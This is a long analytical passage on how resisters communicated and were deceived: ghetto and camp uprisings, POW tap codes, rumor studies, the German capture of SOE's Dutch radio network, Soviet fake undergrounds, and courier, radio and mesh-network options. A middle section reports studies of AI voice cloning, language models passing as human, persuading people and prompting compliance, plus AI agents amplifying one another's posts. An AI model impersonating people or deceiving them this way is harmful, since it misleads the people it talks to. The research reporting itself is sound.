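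At Treblinka, the SS gave prisoners a door or lock from the armory to repair, and the locksmiths secretly copied the key. Keiler, in a popular history of the revolt, also describes how the deputy commander caught one of the plotters, a doctor named Chorążycki, with money for bribes. Chorążycki swallowed poison before anyone could question him. On the day of the revolt, an SS man became suspicious, so the plotters had to start early, before they had handed out all the weapons. Nobody had cut the telephone line, so the commandant could call for help. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Jewish Uprisings in Camps* estimates that about 1,000 prisoners took part.

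The Auschwitz revolt began among the Sonderkommando, prisoners whom the SS forced to work in the gas chambers and crematoria. Women at a nearby munitions factory stole tiny amounts of gunpowder for them and passed it from hand to hand. The wider camp underground wanted to wait for the Red Army, but the Sonderkommando couldn't, because the SS regularly killed its members and replaced them. As in the experiments with unequal payoffs, the two groups had different interests and did not act together. The revolt started when the SS came to take away about 300 of the men. They fought with what History News Network calls "a handful of axes, hammers and rocks." Men at a second crematorium joined them, but the rest of the camp did not. The SS later hanged four of the women, three weeks before Soviet troops arrived.

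Warsaw's Jewish Fighting Organization formed on July 28, 1942, during the deportation of more than 260,000 people from the ghetto to Treblinka. It called on people to resist, but Yad Vashem's *Jewish Fighting Organization, Warsaw* says they did not respond. In January 1943, its members fired on German troops who had come to deport more people, and the Germans withdrew after a few days. Many inhabitants then began preparing hiding places.

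The Germans returned on April 19 to empty the ghetto. Lehnstaedt estimates that the two fighting organizations had no more than 600 members combined. The larger one had two rifles and several hundred pistols with at most 15 rounds each. Even so, the fighters drove the first German columns out of the ghetto.

On the second day of the uprising, Stroop cut off the ghetto's water, electricity and gas. People held out for weeks afterwards. They had more than 600 underground hideouts, many with stored food, and appointed people to ration it, guard the exits and enforce silence. They slept by day and went out at night, when the Germans mostly stayed away. The SS drove them out by burning the ghetto building by building, until smoke and lack of air made even the bunkers uninhabitable. Some fighters escaped through the sewers, and many of them fought again in the city's 1944 rising.

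Stroop reported 16 German dead, while the Home Army estimated 86. Lehnstaedt thinks Stroop probably left out his non-German auxiliaries. By either count, the Germans lost few men in the uprising.

In the camps, most opportunities for revolt arose because the captors needed prisoners to mend locks, sew suits and work in the munitions factory. Sobibor had only about 17 Germans and some 120 auxiliaries on duty on the day of the uprising. The Germans kept regular habits and did not expect the prisoners who worked as tailors to attack them. A camp watched by machines might offer fewer such opportunities.

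### Why some ghettos fought

Uprisings were rare. The political scientist Evgeny Finkel collected data on 1,005 ghettos in Poland and the Soviet Union and found organized armed uprisings in 30 (3 percent). The US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2000) counts armed resistance in 50 ghettos and 23 camps, apparently using a looser definition. Underground groups were more common. Facing History & Ourselves' *The Warsaw Ghetto Uprising* reports them in more than 100 ghettos, though some aimed to escape rather than fight inside the ghetto.

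The sociologist Rachel Einwohner argues that people fought once they were certain they would die. In *Hope and Honor* (2022), she compares Warsaw, where there was an uprising, with Vilna, where activists planned one but could not carry it out, and Łódź, where nobody seems to have planned one. Her evidence includes about 120 video testimonies (Ozacky Stern, 2024). Marek Edelman, one of the Warsaw uprising's leaders, recalls in the National WWII Museum's *The Warsaw Ghetto Uprising* that in the summer of 1942 most people there could not believe that deportation meant death. By the following spring, most of their relatives were dead, few still had hope, and obedience no longer offered any safety, as in the burned villages of Belorussia.

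The Vilna case suggests that it isn't enough for only activists to reach this conclusion. Members of its underground warned in January 1942 that the Germans meant to kill every Jew in Europe. But the head of the ghetto's Jewish council told people that work would save them, and most preferred to believe him. In July 1943, the Germans threatened to destroy the ghetto unless the underground's commander, Yitzhak Wittenberg, was handed over. Frightened residents turned against the underground until he gave himself up. Many of the fighters later left for the forests.

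Einwohner and Maher (2011), in *Threat Assessment and Collective-Action Emergence*, add two death camps to the comparison. They find that mass resistance occurred in Warsaw and Sobibor, where Jews correctly judged the threat, but not in Łódź or Bełżec, where they did not. The evidence from Bełżec is very limited because only two survivors left substantial testimony, and one was murdered in 1946 before he finished giving it. Prisoners there could have planned a revolt without anyone surviving to report it.

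Finkel (2015), in *The Phoenix Effect of State Repression*, attributes the uprisings to activists' earlier experience. He argues that when a government arrests particular activists, the others learn how to work in secret, but that people learn much less when it persecutes everybody. The Soviets had occupied eastern Poland for nearly two years before the Germans took it in 1941. They had banned Zionist youth groups, some of which kept meeting and printing leaflets in secret. Of the 30 uprisings, 23 took place in eastern Poland, in about 7 percent of the region's ghettos, compared with about 1 percent in the rest of Poland.

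Finkel also compares three ghettos. In Białystok, Zionists with experience from the Soviet years led an uprising. Kraków's Zionists wanted to rebel too, but lacked the skills and never managed it inside the ghetto. In Minsk, a Communist-led underground instead smuggled people to partisans in the forest. Thousands of people escaped from Minsk, far more than from most ghettos where people fought, though it would be classed as a failure if only uprisings were counted.

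In an online appendix, Finkel tests the argument on 339 Polish ghettos. The odds of an uprising rose steeply with the number of Zionist Organization members in the town before the war. The odds were about 4.4 times as high in the east, but uprisings were so rare that the plausible range runs from no effect to a roughly twentyfold increase. A wall or fence around the ghetto made no detectable difference, though this estimate is just as imprecise. Finkel had no direct measure of people's skills.

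The east differed in other ways too. German units had been shooting Jews close to their homes there since 1941, so survivors had better evidence of what was coming than people taken by train to distant camps. Forests and partisans were also nearer. Finkel's regional pattern therefore fits Einwohner's explanation almost as well as his own, and both may be right, since a group needs both a reason to revolt and some idea of how to do it.

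### Forty days at Kengir

Political prisoners took over the Soviet camp of Kengir, in Kazakhstan, in May 1954, about a year after Stalin's death. Many were Ukrainians or Lithuanians who had fought in anti-Soviet undergrounds, and they had already killed informers in the camp. The authorities sent in several hundred ordinary criminals, apparently to intimidate the political prisoners, but the criminals joined them. Together they broke through the walls between the men's section, the women's section and the yard that held the food stores and workshops.

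Several thousand prisoners then ran the camp for forty days under an elected committee. When the authorities cut off the electricity, prisoners built a small generator that ran on tap water. They also flew kites that dropped leaflets over the nearby town. On June 26, troops attacked with tanks. Official files record fewer than 50 deaths, while survivors estimated 500 or more.

The prisoners could last this long because Moscow negotiated first, although tanks could have ended the revolt in its first week. The new leaders had not yet decided how to treat the camps, and they wanted the prisoners back at work.

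### Tapping through walls in Hanoi

American airmen whom North Vietnam captured from 1964 onward often spent months or years alone in a cell, and guards punished them for talking. In 1965, Carlyle Harris, an Air Force captain, taught other prisoners a code he remembered from a conversation during survival training. The code arranges the alphabet, without K, in five rows of five letters. A prisoner taps the row number, pauses, then taps the letter's place in that row. H, the third letter in the second row, is two taps, then three. An average English letter takes about six taps, so the men abbreviated heavily. They could also cough the code or sweep a floor in its rhythm.

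A prisoner could check whether the person on the other side of a wall was American by tapping the first five beats of the jingle "Shave and a Haircut." An American would know to answer with the last two. The guards found out about the tapping and tortured men for it, but could not stop it for long.

Prisoners tapped their names and ranks to one another, and the most senior officer within reach took command. If the guards moved him, the next in line took over without a vote or a meeting. James Stockdale, a senior Navy officer who spent about four years in solitary confinement, used the tap code to send rules on what to refuse, such as bowing in public or reading propaganda on the radio. Under torture, nearly everyone eventually gave the interrogators something. The rules were to resist as long as possible and then start again, so that men who had broken would keep cooperating with the other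 prisoners.

These prisoners had advantages that the prisoners at Sobibor lacked. They shared a language, training and a chain of command before their capture, and North Vietnam wanted most of them alive to bargain with. Their network maintained discipline but did not free them. Two men escaped from a Hanoi prison in May 1969, but the North Vietnamese recaptured them within a day, tortured one to death, and tortured many prisoners who had stayed behind.

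The network got information out. Douglas Hegdahl, a young sailor who had fallen off his ship, pretended to be so foolish that guards let him wander the prison yard with a broom. He memorized the names of about 250 prisoners and took them home when North Vietnam released him in August 1969.

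## Rumor, and resistance networks run by their enemies

American prisoners in Hanoi tested a stranger behind a wall with five beats of a jingle. A guard who had learned the answer could have passed the test, and a prisoner in solitary confinement had nobody else to ask. People who lose most of their communications have the same difficulty verifying almost every message.

Suppose a town has three independent sources of news, each right 80 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and people believe whatever at least two of them report. They will be right about 90 percent of the time. If there is only one source, or if all three get their news from the same courier, people will be right 80 percent of the time. An opponent trying to mislead the town must take over two of the three independent sources, but only the single source or the shared courier in the other cases. People who badly need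 news will also tend to trust their last channel, because no other report contradicts it.

### How stories change in the retelling

For *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), Gordon Allport and Leo Postman showed a volunteer a slide of a busy scene. The volunteer described it to someone who had not seen it, who passed the description on, and so on through six or seven people. About 70 percent of the details disappeared within five or six retellings. People exaggerated what was left and changed it to fit their expectations. One slide showed a white man holding a razor and talking to a Black man on a subway train. In more than half of the trials with this slide, someone in the chain said the Black man was holding the razor.

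Listeners in these experiments couldn't ask questions, hear a second version or go and look for themselves. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, whom the US government had interned with other Japanese Americans during the war, thought real rumors work differently. In *Improvised News* (1966), he describes rumor as people working out together what is happening when official news fails them. One person brings a report, another doubts it, and a third remembers something that explains it.

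Some rumors do get more accurate. Theodore Caplow, who had to report on rumors in his US Army unit in the Pacific, writes in *Rumors in War* (1947) that the true ones lasted longer and spread further. Soldiers passed rumors along regular channels and remembered who had been wrong before. In 1965, H. Taylor Buckner proposed that people who are able and willing to be critical make a rumor more accurate when they hear several versions of it, while uncritical people make it less accurate the more they talk. His explanation fits both Caplow's soldiers and the laboratory chains.

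Compartmentation puts members of a secret organization in much the same position as Allport and Postman's volunteers. A member with only one contact hears one version of a story and can't check it with others without breaking the rules.

### Delays in New Orleans

After Hurricane Katrina, officials repeated false stories of mass murder in the Superdome, where thousands of people were sheltering. The *Times-Picayune*, the local newspaper, reported that a federal doctor arrived with a refrigerated truck to collect 200 bodies, but there were six. Four people had died of natural causes, one of an overdose, and one in an apparent suicide.

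Such stories also delayed help. In *Fear Exceeded Crime's Reality in New Orleans* (2005), Jim Dwyer and Christopher Drew of the *New York Times* describe paramedics who had to wait almost ten hours to enter the nearby town of Slidell because a state trooper had reported that an armed mob was seizing boats. The mob turned out to be two men escaping from their flooded street. At the city's convention center, where thousands of people lacked food and water, the National Guard waited until it had assembled about 1,000 troops, who met no resistance when they went in.

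Nobody had planned any of this, but an opponent could deliberately keep a rescue party or a band of partisans away from a town with one believable report of an ambush.

### A captured radio in The Hague

SOE, the British organization behind the coded BBC phrases, also dropped agents into the occupied Netherlands. From March 1942, German intelligence ran SOE's Dutch network, an operation known as the *Englandspiel*, or England game. TracesOfWar's *England game* describes how it worked.

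Huub Lauwers, a radio operator, had parachuted in with a saboteur, Thijs Taconis, in November 1941. A Dutch reserve officer who was helping Taconis trusted George Ridderhof, an informer for the Abwehr, German military intelligence. On March 6, 1942, the Germans arrested Lauwers with three coded messages he had not yet sent.

SOE had prepared its operators for capture. Each had a security check, a deliberate error that showed London he was free. Lauwers's check was to misspell every sixteenth character, or a multiple of sixteen. His instructors had told him he could work for the Germans if they caught him, provided he left the check out. He told the Germans his check was a misspelling of the word "stop." On March 19, he sent their first message without the real check. All 17 messages he had sent while free had contained it.

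London noticed the omission, but Charles Blizard, who headed SOE's Dutch section, put it down to poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or interference. He postponed the arrival of an agent but went ahead with a drop of supplies. His explanation had some basis, since weak transmitters often garbled messages. But SOE looked into each missing check separately and so never noticed the pattern. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, broke off contact when one of its captured operators left out his check.

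SOE soon sent the agent after all. Nol Baatsen landed on the night of March 27–28, and Ridderhof met him with the correct password. Two Dutch policemen working for the Germans then arrested him. His interrogators told him that London had betrayed him. They told later prisoners the same, and mentioned details such as the color of a classroom wall at the training school. Each prisoner thought he was the first to be caught and that the Germans already knew everything. Many talked as a result, and the Germans used what they said to convince the next prisoner.

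A second captured operator, Han Jordaan, also left out his security check. London told him to teach another operator how to use one, and not to forget his own. Jordaan then had little choice but to give it to the Germans. SOE's French section could be just as careless. The CIA's *Review SOE in France* quotes the section's message to an operator whom the Germans were forcing to transmit: "Why have you forgotten security check?" Lauwers later said he had also worked the word "caught" into his signals. Nobody can confirm this, because the British burned the telegrams after the war.

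Hermann Giskes, the Abwehr officer in charge, also gave London evidence that SOE's network was active. When SOE ordered an attack on a German radio station at Kootwijk, his men fired blanks there for a few minutes, and the next day's Dutch newspapers reported a failed attack. SOE awarded a decoration to Taconis, who was in prison. When London asked the network's leader to report in person, Giskes said the man had died in a gunfight.

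The deception spread to Dutch resisters who had no radio. Anton van der Waals, another informer, told people around the socialist leader Koos Vorrink that he worked for London. They asked him to prove it by getting an announcement broadcast on Radio Oranje, the Dutch exile government's station. The Germans requested the announcement over one of the captured radios, and the station aired it. More than 150 arrests followed. Like the French banker's sentence on the BBC, this test shows only that someone can get a message to London, which the Germans could also do.

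Some warnings reached Britain without passing through the captured radios. The Royal Air Force lost 12 aircraft and 83 men on these flights, a loss rate of more than 10 percent of sorties, when 1 to 3 percent was normal. Two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from prison at the end of August 1943. Giskes at once radioed London that the Gestapo had turned them into German spies. The two men reached Switzerland in November and told the Dutch military attaché there that the Germans controlled the whole network. SOE still arrested them when they got to London the following February, and they were not free until June.

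By then the deception had ended. London's messages contained so little that the Germans guessed that London had discovered it, and Giskes signed off with a mocking telegram promising future visitors the same reception as before. CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964) reports that the telegram went out on three radio links between April 1 and 4, 1944, the last time only in part.

The Municipality of The Hague's *Attend a commemoration ceremony* counts 54 captured agents. According to Time's *Operation North Pole*, a review of Giskes's memoir, the Nazis executed 47 of them, although Giskes had promised they would live. TracesOfWar's *Memorial and Grave Victims Englandspiel* also gives 47, but for agents the SS murdered at the Mauthausen concentration camp in September 1944. Seven of those were British, and other Dutch agents had died elsewhere, so the two figures don't seem to count the same people.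 The Dutch historian Loe de Jong puts the total victims at 130 dead and more than 200 imprisoned.

Many Dutch people later suspected that the British had sacrificed the agents on purpose, but no investigation found evidence of this.

The harm continued after the game was exposed. Frans van Bilsen, who had sheltered Dourlein and Ubbink and taken them to the Belgian border, was wrongly suspected of working for the Germans, and a resistance group killed him in January 1944. Another agent who escaped got little help, because London had warned the Dutch resistance not to trust the old network.

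### The Trust and WiN's fifth command

The Germans took over a network that SOE had started. In the 1920s, the Soviet secret police had gone further by creating an organization themselves and offering it to their enemies. Macmillan's *The Trust*, from a book by Thomas Rid, describes how the police found an opening in November 1921, when Soviet agents intercepted a letter in Estonia. The letter praised Alexander Yakushev, a Soviet official who had told Russian monarchists there that opponents of the Bolsheviks were already working inside the government.

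The police forced Yakushev to work for them and sent him to meet Russian exiles as the "foreign minister" of a monarchist underground, the Trust. Roth (2025) notes in *The Trust* that historians disagree on whether the police invented this underground or took over a real one. Yakushev told the exiles that communism was rotting from within, so they should leave the work to the Trust and above all avoid terrorism and foreign intervention.

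In 1922, he met three representatives of General Pyotr Wrangel, the exiles' most influential commander, and convinced only one of them, the journalist Vasily Shulgin. Another asked how such a large conspiracy could survive among so many police agents, and the third found the story too well rehearsed for someone who had lived under Soviet rule.

The Trust could provide impressive proof when it had to. It won over one doubter, a Russian exile in Helsinki, by getting his brother out of the Soviet Union. In December 1925 it took Shulgin on a secret tour of the country, and its members then checked the book he wrote about the trip. The police had arranged both the brother's exit and the tour. Police agents also lured two prominent enemies across the border. Both men had had doubts, and neither returned. Boris Savinkov, an anti-Bolshevik revolutionary, came in August 1924 at the invitation of a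 second fake organization, and Sidney Reilly, a former British spy, followed in September 1925.

In April 1927, Eduard Opperput, one of the Trust's agents, fled to Finland and exposed it. He may still have been working for the police, since the revelation demoralized the exiles. The historian Richard Spence argues that the Trust never controlled the émigrés and that Soviet writers exaggerated its success in the 1960s. Roth, a former CIA officer, thinks Spence goes too far, because the operation bought the regime time to recover from the civil war. The Soviets chose which files outsiders could see, so nobody can settle how much difference the Trust made.

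After the Second World War, Poland's communist security service did much the same to Freedom and Independence (WiN), an underground successor to the Home Army. According to Dąbrowski's *Zaplątani w operację Cezary*, the service broke up WiN's four real commands, then invented a fifth. The fake command was meant to collect information on WiN's supporters abroad and on the CIA in Central Europe. Tim Weiner's history of the CIA, *Legacy of Ashes*, reports that the fake organization claimed to have 500 soldiers and 20,000 armed partisans.

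The fifth command ran from spring 1948 to December 1952. IPN's *70 rocznica zakończenia operacji Cezary* puts the takings at 17 radio sets and more than a million dollars, and Polish History's *Kroków siedem do końca* mentions several hundred kilograms of gold. The security service closed the operation mainly because it feared the Americans were about to see through it, then publicized it to ridicule the CIA. The service ran a nearly identical deception against the remnants of the Ukrainian underground, according to IPN's *Promocja książki Igora Hałagidy Prowokacja Zenona*.

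SOE and the Russian exiles asked for evidence, but it came from the people they were trying to check, or over a channel those people controlled, so each successful test made them more confident without making them safer. MI6 did better in the Netherlands because it had agreed on a sign in advance and stopped communicating when the sign was missing. Modern encryption can show which device or key a message came from, but a prisoner can be forced to use his own key, so he would still need a way to signal that he is not free.

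### Cloned voices and invented people

Giskes needed captured operators, German radiomen and someone to write every telegram, and at its peak the game used about a dozen radio links. An AI could write as thousands of invented people at once, and it could also imitate particular people. Radio operators had a recognizable touch on the Morse key that a skilled enemy could copy, and software can now copy a person's voice.

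In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid played listeners pairs of recordings. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same person, listeners thought they were hearing the same speaker about 80 percent of the time. They recognized a cloned voice as artificial only about 60 percent of the time. Nadine Lavan and colleagues (2025) found that people took 58 percent of cloned voices for human, compared with 62 percent of real ones. The listeners didn't know the speakers personally. A mother might do better with her own son's voice, or worse if she were panicking on a bad line.

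Text is at least as easy to fake. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then say which was human. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, people picked it as the human 73 percent of the time.

Language models can also change people's minds. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The most persuasive setup moved people's opinions on political issues by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. During a blackout, people would find it harder to check those claims.

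Requests are more dangerous to a secret organization than arguments. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, had volunteers exchange messages for a week with a person or a language model, without knowing which. Afterwards, 46 percent complied with the model's request and 18 percent with the human's. The experiment was small and the request was harmless, but informers like Van der Waals also built trust before they asked for names.

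Invented people can support one another's stories, too. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum, some in the voice of a rape victim or a trauma counselor. In a draft they withdrew after ethics complaints, they reported changing people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did, and said nobody in the forum had suggested that the comments might come from an AI. Gian Marco Orlando and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of AI agents, some of them assigned to promote a candidate. Telling these agents who their teammates were was enough to make them repeat and amplify one another's posts, almost as well as when they planned together. A reader who saw ten such accounts agree might mistake a single source for ten.

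All these experiments used models that are now at least a year old, and newer ones are probably more convincing. But a cloned voice still needs a phone, a radio or a loudspeaker. An opponent that cut every channel would lose this way of deceiving people, so it would have a reason to keep some open.

### Approved accounts in Iran

Iran's government kept some channels open during its shutdowns in 2026. ASL19, a group that helps Iranians get around censorship, tracked 97 verified X accounts based in Iran for *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026). Between January 8 and 18, while most of the country was offline, 64 of them published 1,368 posts. Many described the protesters as terrorists or as tools of the CIA and Israel's Mossad.

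After the American and Israeli strikes began on February 28, 90 of the accounts posted 40,591 times in eight weeks. They included news agencies, members of parliament, academics and little-known accounts that repeated the official line. Several falsely claimed that Iran had shot down advanced American fighter jets. A government spokesperson said that access went to people "who can better deliver the message." An American interviewer asked the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, why he was online when most Iranians were not, and he answered, "Because I'm the voice of Iranians."

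ASL19 chose accounts that were already known to stay online during shutdowns, so its figures can't show how many Iranians had such access. They also don't show whether anyone believed the posts. Most people in Iran couldn't open X, and the main audience was abroad. Foreigners who wanted to help the protesters, or to learn whether protests were continuing, would have seen far more posts from the government's supporters than from its opponents. Their position was closer to that of SOE in London than to that of the resisters in the Netherlands.

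### What is harder to fake

People who meet face to face can avoid most of these tricks. Software can't impersonate a cousin in person, and old friends can ask each other about things that nobody wrote down. But a meeting can only confirm who someone is, not whom they work for or whether what they have heard is true. Ridderhof and Van der Waals deceived people in person. In August 1943, Giskes even arranged for a sergeant named Knoppers, who believed he was working for the resistance, to travel to England with reports that Giskes's side had written. Blizard's successor took his arrival as a sign that all was well.

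The persuasion experiments may also overstate how well an AI could persuade people in danger. Changing a survey answer carries no risk, while someone told by phone to bring a rifle to a bridge at midnight has good reason to hesitate. But fear does not always make people skeptical. For *Rumor Has It* (2017), Kelly Greenhill and Ben Oppenheim surveyed people in areas of Thailand and the Philippines with active insurgencies. Respondents were more likely to believe a rumor if they felt threatened, had heard it repeatedly, or thought it fit their existing views.

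Direct experience of events seems to protect people better against false rumors. *Seeing Is Disbelieving* (2021), by Daniel Silverman, Karl Kaltenthaler and Munqith Dagher, compared what Iraqis believed about the American-led bombing campaign against the Islamic State. Those who had lived where the bombs fell were less likely to accept false claims about the campaign. An AI could therefore probably convince people that the next town had surrendered more easily than it could mislead them about their own street.

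## Tests of couriers, radios and phone-to-phone networks

People can still carry news between towns on foot. In August 1680, the Pueblo peoples of what is now New Mexico used runners to start a revolt against Spanish rule in villages hundreds of miles apart.

### Knotted cords in New Mexico

Po'pay, a religious leader whom the Spanish had whipped for "sorcery," planned the revolt from the northern village of Taos. Suina's *Pueblo Runners and the Pueblo Revolt-1680* describes two rounds of messages. In late spring, runners took deerskin pictures to the villages to announce an uprising at the August new moon. In August, they brought each village a cord with one knot for each day left. The villagers were to untie one knot a day and attack when none were left, on August 11. As with Chruściel's order in Warsaw, no village had to wait for a reply from the others.

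On August 8, two young runners, Nicolas Catua and Pedro Omtua, left the village of Tesuque with cords, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In 1680, Pueblo Natives in the Southwest Launched the First Successful* (2026). Leaders of some of the villages they visited didn't want to take part and warned the Spanish, who arrested the two men on August 9 and tortured them until they revealed the plan. That evening, Tesuque sent out new runners to tell the other villages to attack the next day.

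Villages near the main road rose on August 10, but the Hopi, more than 300 miles away, did not hear of the new date. Even a relay of runners going six miles an hour day and night would have needed about 50 hours to reach them. The Hopi still joined the revolt, and the delay did little harm because they faced only a few missionaries. The rebels killed about 400 people, and the Spanish stayed away for twelve years.

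Much of what historians know about the cords comes from prisoners the Spanish interrogated more than a year later. One said Po'pay had threatened to kill anyone who refused to join, but a prisoner had good reason to say this whether or not it was true.

### How riots spread in England in 1830

The Pueblo runners carried a plan, but unrest can also spread without one. In the Swing riots of 1830–31, English farm laborers burned barns, smashed threshing machines and demanded higher wages. In *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (2021), Aidt, Leon and Satchell mapped 2,818 incidents across 10,335 parishes over 40 weeks. They compared each parish with itself from week to week, so lasting differences between parishes, such as poverty, can't explain the results.

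Parishes counted as neighbors if they were within 10 kilometers of each other, about as far as most laborers usually traveled. One extra riot in a neighboring parish added 0.0029 riots the following week, compared with an average of 0.0054 riots per parish per week. A parish had about 34 neighbors, so a typical riot led to roughly 0.1 more riots nearby a week later. In the busiest weeks, a similar calculation gives 1.7 more riots for each riot.

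Parishes near a fair had more riots in the week after the fair, mainly when riots had already broken out nearby. Being near a coach stop or a town with a newspaper made no detectable difference. Most laborers couldn't read, and they apparently heard the news from people they met. The riots stayed largely within Kent until the end of October, then reached much of the southeast, the Midlands and East Anglia in November.

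Arson and other acts that needed only a few people spread about twice as strongly as acts that needed ten or more. Arrests reduced later riots in the same parish but not in neighboring ones. Unrest spread more easily to parishes that had sent petitions to parliament, a sign of local activists. Word of mouth can spread an example across a country in weeks, but the rioters never had to act on the same day.

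### Radio

Radio is much faster than couriers and can work without local infrastructure, on battery power. After Hurricane Maria, the American Red Cross asked ARRL, the US association of amateur radio operators, for volunteers, and 22 went to Puerto Rico, where they helped send survivors' names to the mainland. After Hurricane Helene cut off much of western North Carolina in 2024, people around Asheville relied on a repeater on Mount Mitchell. A repeater is an automatic station, usually on high ground, that receives weak signals and sends them out again more strongly. Operators used it to report blocked roads and ask for checks on relatives, while neighbors without a license listened on cheap receivers.

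Only one person can usefully speak on a channel at a time, so if each exchange takes 30 seconds, a channel can handle 120 an hour. That is enough for emergencies but not for a whole town's private conversations. The hurricane operators also gave their names and locations openly.

Shortwave broadcasts travel farther because the upper atmosphere bends their signals back to the ground, sometimes thousands of kilometers away. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the BBC began broadcasting four hours of English-language news a day by shortwave to Ukraine and parts of Russia. Like the BBC's coded phrases to France, these broadcasts don't expose the people who listen. An opponent can try to drown them out by broadcasting noise on the same frequency. The Soviet Union did this to Western stations for decades, with more success in cities than in the countryside. The transmitter also has to be somewhere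 the opponent can't reach.

Transmitting is riskier, as the Polish underground's radio operators found. Two receivers with directional antennas each give a line toward the transmitter, which is where the lines cross. An error of two degrees at 20 kilometers puts the line about 700 meters off, close enough to start a search on foot. Newer systems compare when a signal arrives at several receivers. Radio waves travel 300 meters in a millionth of a second, so accurate clocks can narrow the area further. Iran's authorities could look for smuggled satellite terminals in a similar way, because those also have to transmit.

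### Messages that hop between devices

In a mesh network, each device passes on messages for the others. Phone apps such as Bridgefy and BitChat do this over Bluetooth. They usually use flooding, in which every phone that receives a new message sends it to all the phones in range. LoRa ("long range") radios are small separate devices that send very little data over much longer distances. Meshtastic is free software that links them in a mesh network for text messages.

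Mesh networks need enough users close together. If devices are scattered at random, a message can cross a large area only when each device has, on average, about 4.5 others in range. With a Bluetooth range of 50 meters, that takes about 570 active phones per square kilometer, or one resident in nine in a city with 5,000 people per square kilometer. LoRa radios with a range of two kilometers would need only about one device per three square kilometers. People can also carry stored messages across gaps on foot, but this may take hours. A Bluetooth mesh is therefore easier to form in a crowd, where people can also talk to each other, than between neighborhoods.

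LoRa gets its range by sending slowly. *Resilience Analysis in Off-Grid LoRa Mesh Networks* (2026) tested Meshtastic radios in a laboratory by weakening the signal between them step by step. On the slowest setting, they could read a signal about 63 times weaker than the background noise. Below that level the connection failed abruptly, so a user might get little warning before walking out of range. The test left out hills and buildings, which often limit range in practice.

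Suppose a LoRa radio sends 1,000 bits per second, roughly Meshtastic's usual speed, and a short text takes up 1,000 bits. Each hop takes one second, so five hops take five seconds. If each hop works 90 percent of the time and there is only one path, the text gets through all five 59 percent of the time. Flooding, in which radios repeat the texts they receive, helps by giving each text several paths, but the repeats use up capacity. If 30 radios share a channel and each repeats every text once, one text occupies the channel for 30 seconds, so all 30 users together can send at most two texts a minute. Meshtastic radios skip some repeats, which raises this limit, but simultaneous transmissions can destroy messages.

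*A Position- and Energy-Aware Routing Strategy for Subterranean LoRa Mesh Networks* (2025) simulated heavy traffic in an underground network, with 10,000 messages of 20 bytes each. Flooding delivered 88.7 percent of them, in an average of 1.27 seconds. Choosing a route for each message raised this to 96.7 percent and cut the average to 0.58 seconds. These results may not apply to a network carried by a moving crowd, because repeaters in a tunnel are fixed in place.

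The figures in this table are rough, because terrain and equipment vary so much.

| Means | Range | Speed | Capacity | Power | How an opponent detects it | How an opponent fakes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier on foot | 30–50 km a day, more with relays | Hours to days | Whatever one person can carry | None | Checkpoints, searches, informers | Sends an impostor or turns a real courier |
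| Amateur radio | A few km to worldwide | Immediate | One speaker per channel | About 5 watts for a handheld, 100 for long distances | Locates the signal | Imitates a voice or uses a captured radio |
| Shortwave broadcast | Thousands of km | Immediate | Any number of listeners, no replies | Small batteries to listen, often 100 kilowatts or more to broadcast | Finds the transmitter easily, listeners only by searching homes | Broadcasts on the same frequency |
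| Bluetooth mesh | Tens of meters per hop | Seconds in a crowd, hours across gaps | Many texts, until the network clogs | A charged phone | Listens from nearby | Exploits flaws in the app or seizes a phone |
| LoRa mesh | Often several km per hop | About a second per hop | A few short texts a minute | About 0.1 watt to transmit | Locates the signal, from farther away than Bluetooth | Obtains the group's key or seizes a radio |
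| Pager | A city or a country | Seconds | Short texts, usually no replies | Weeks on one battery | Finds the transmitters easily, pagers only by searching | Takes over the transmitters |

### Downloads and delivered messages

Bridgefy became famous during Hong Kong's 2019 protests, when news reports described a surge in downloads. Its developers later claimed more than 6.5 million downloads worldwide. For *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests* (2021), Albrecht, Jensen and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had taken part in the protests. Most had heard of Bridgefy, but none had used it successfully. "It just doesn't work," one said. Participants who had stayed away from the front line thought such apps were more widely used than front-line participants did.

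The Hong Kong government didn't shut down the internet, but huge crowds overloaded the mobile network. Protesters then used ordinary text messages, looked for Wi-Fi or made hand signals. A cutting motion with two fingers meant that the front line needed scissors, and circling the head with the arms meant it needed helmets. Only eleven of the more than 60 people asked took part in the study, so they can't represent a movement of hundreds of thousands, and the study may have missed people who used the app successfully. Still, a download shows only that someone wanted the app or was curious about it.

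During the July 2026 protests at Jantar Mantar in Delhi, the Indian government repeatedly cut or disrupted the internet nearby. Ullekh NP's *CJP Protests* (2026) reports that protesters mostly used BitChat to stay in touch. The protests grew out of the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical youth movement that APC's *From the internet to the streets* (2026) traces to the chief justice's remarks comparing some unemployed young people to cockroaches. Its supporters were also angry about an alleged leak of the national medical entrance exam.

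A government cybercrime agency gave the code-sharing site GitHub three hours to block three BitChat project pages, but the pages were still up at the end of July. The order suggests that officials took the app seriously, but it doesn't show that the app worked well. Protesters told Ullekh NP little about how they used it, and his report has no figures for messages sent or delivered. The shutdowns were also local, like most in India.

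Mesh networks are harder for small groups to use. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026), a study of opponents of an oil pipeline in Uganda, concludes that existing mesh apps are insecure and need mass adoption. Many of these activists couldn't afford a constant internet connection even without a shutdown, so they often used ordinary calls and texts instead.

### Flaws in Bridgefy and newer designs

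Bridgefy also had serious security flaws. *Mesh Messaging in Large-scale Protests* (Albrecht, Blasco and colleagues, 2021), first released in August 2020, showed that an attacker could track users, work out who was talking to whom, read private messages and take down the whole network with one specially made message. An attacker could also send messages in someone else's name, and a false message that seemed to come from a trusted friend could do protesters more harm than getting no message.

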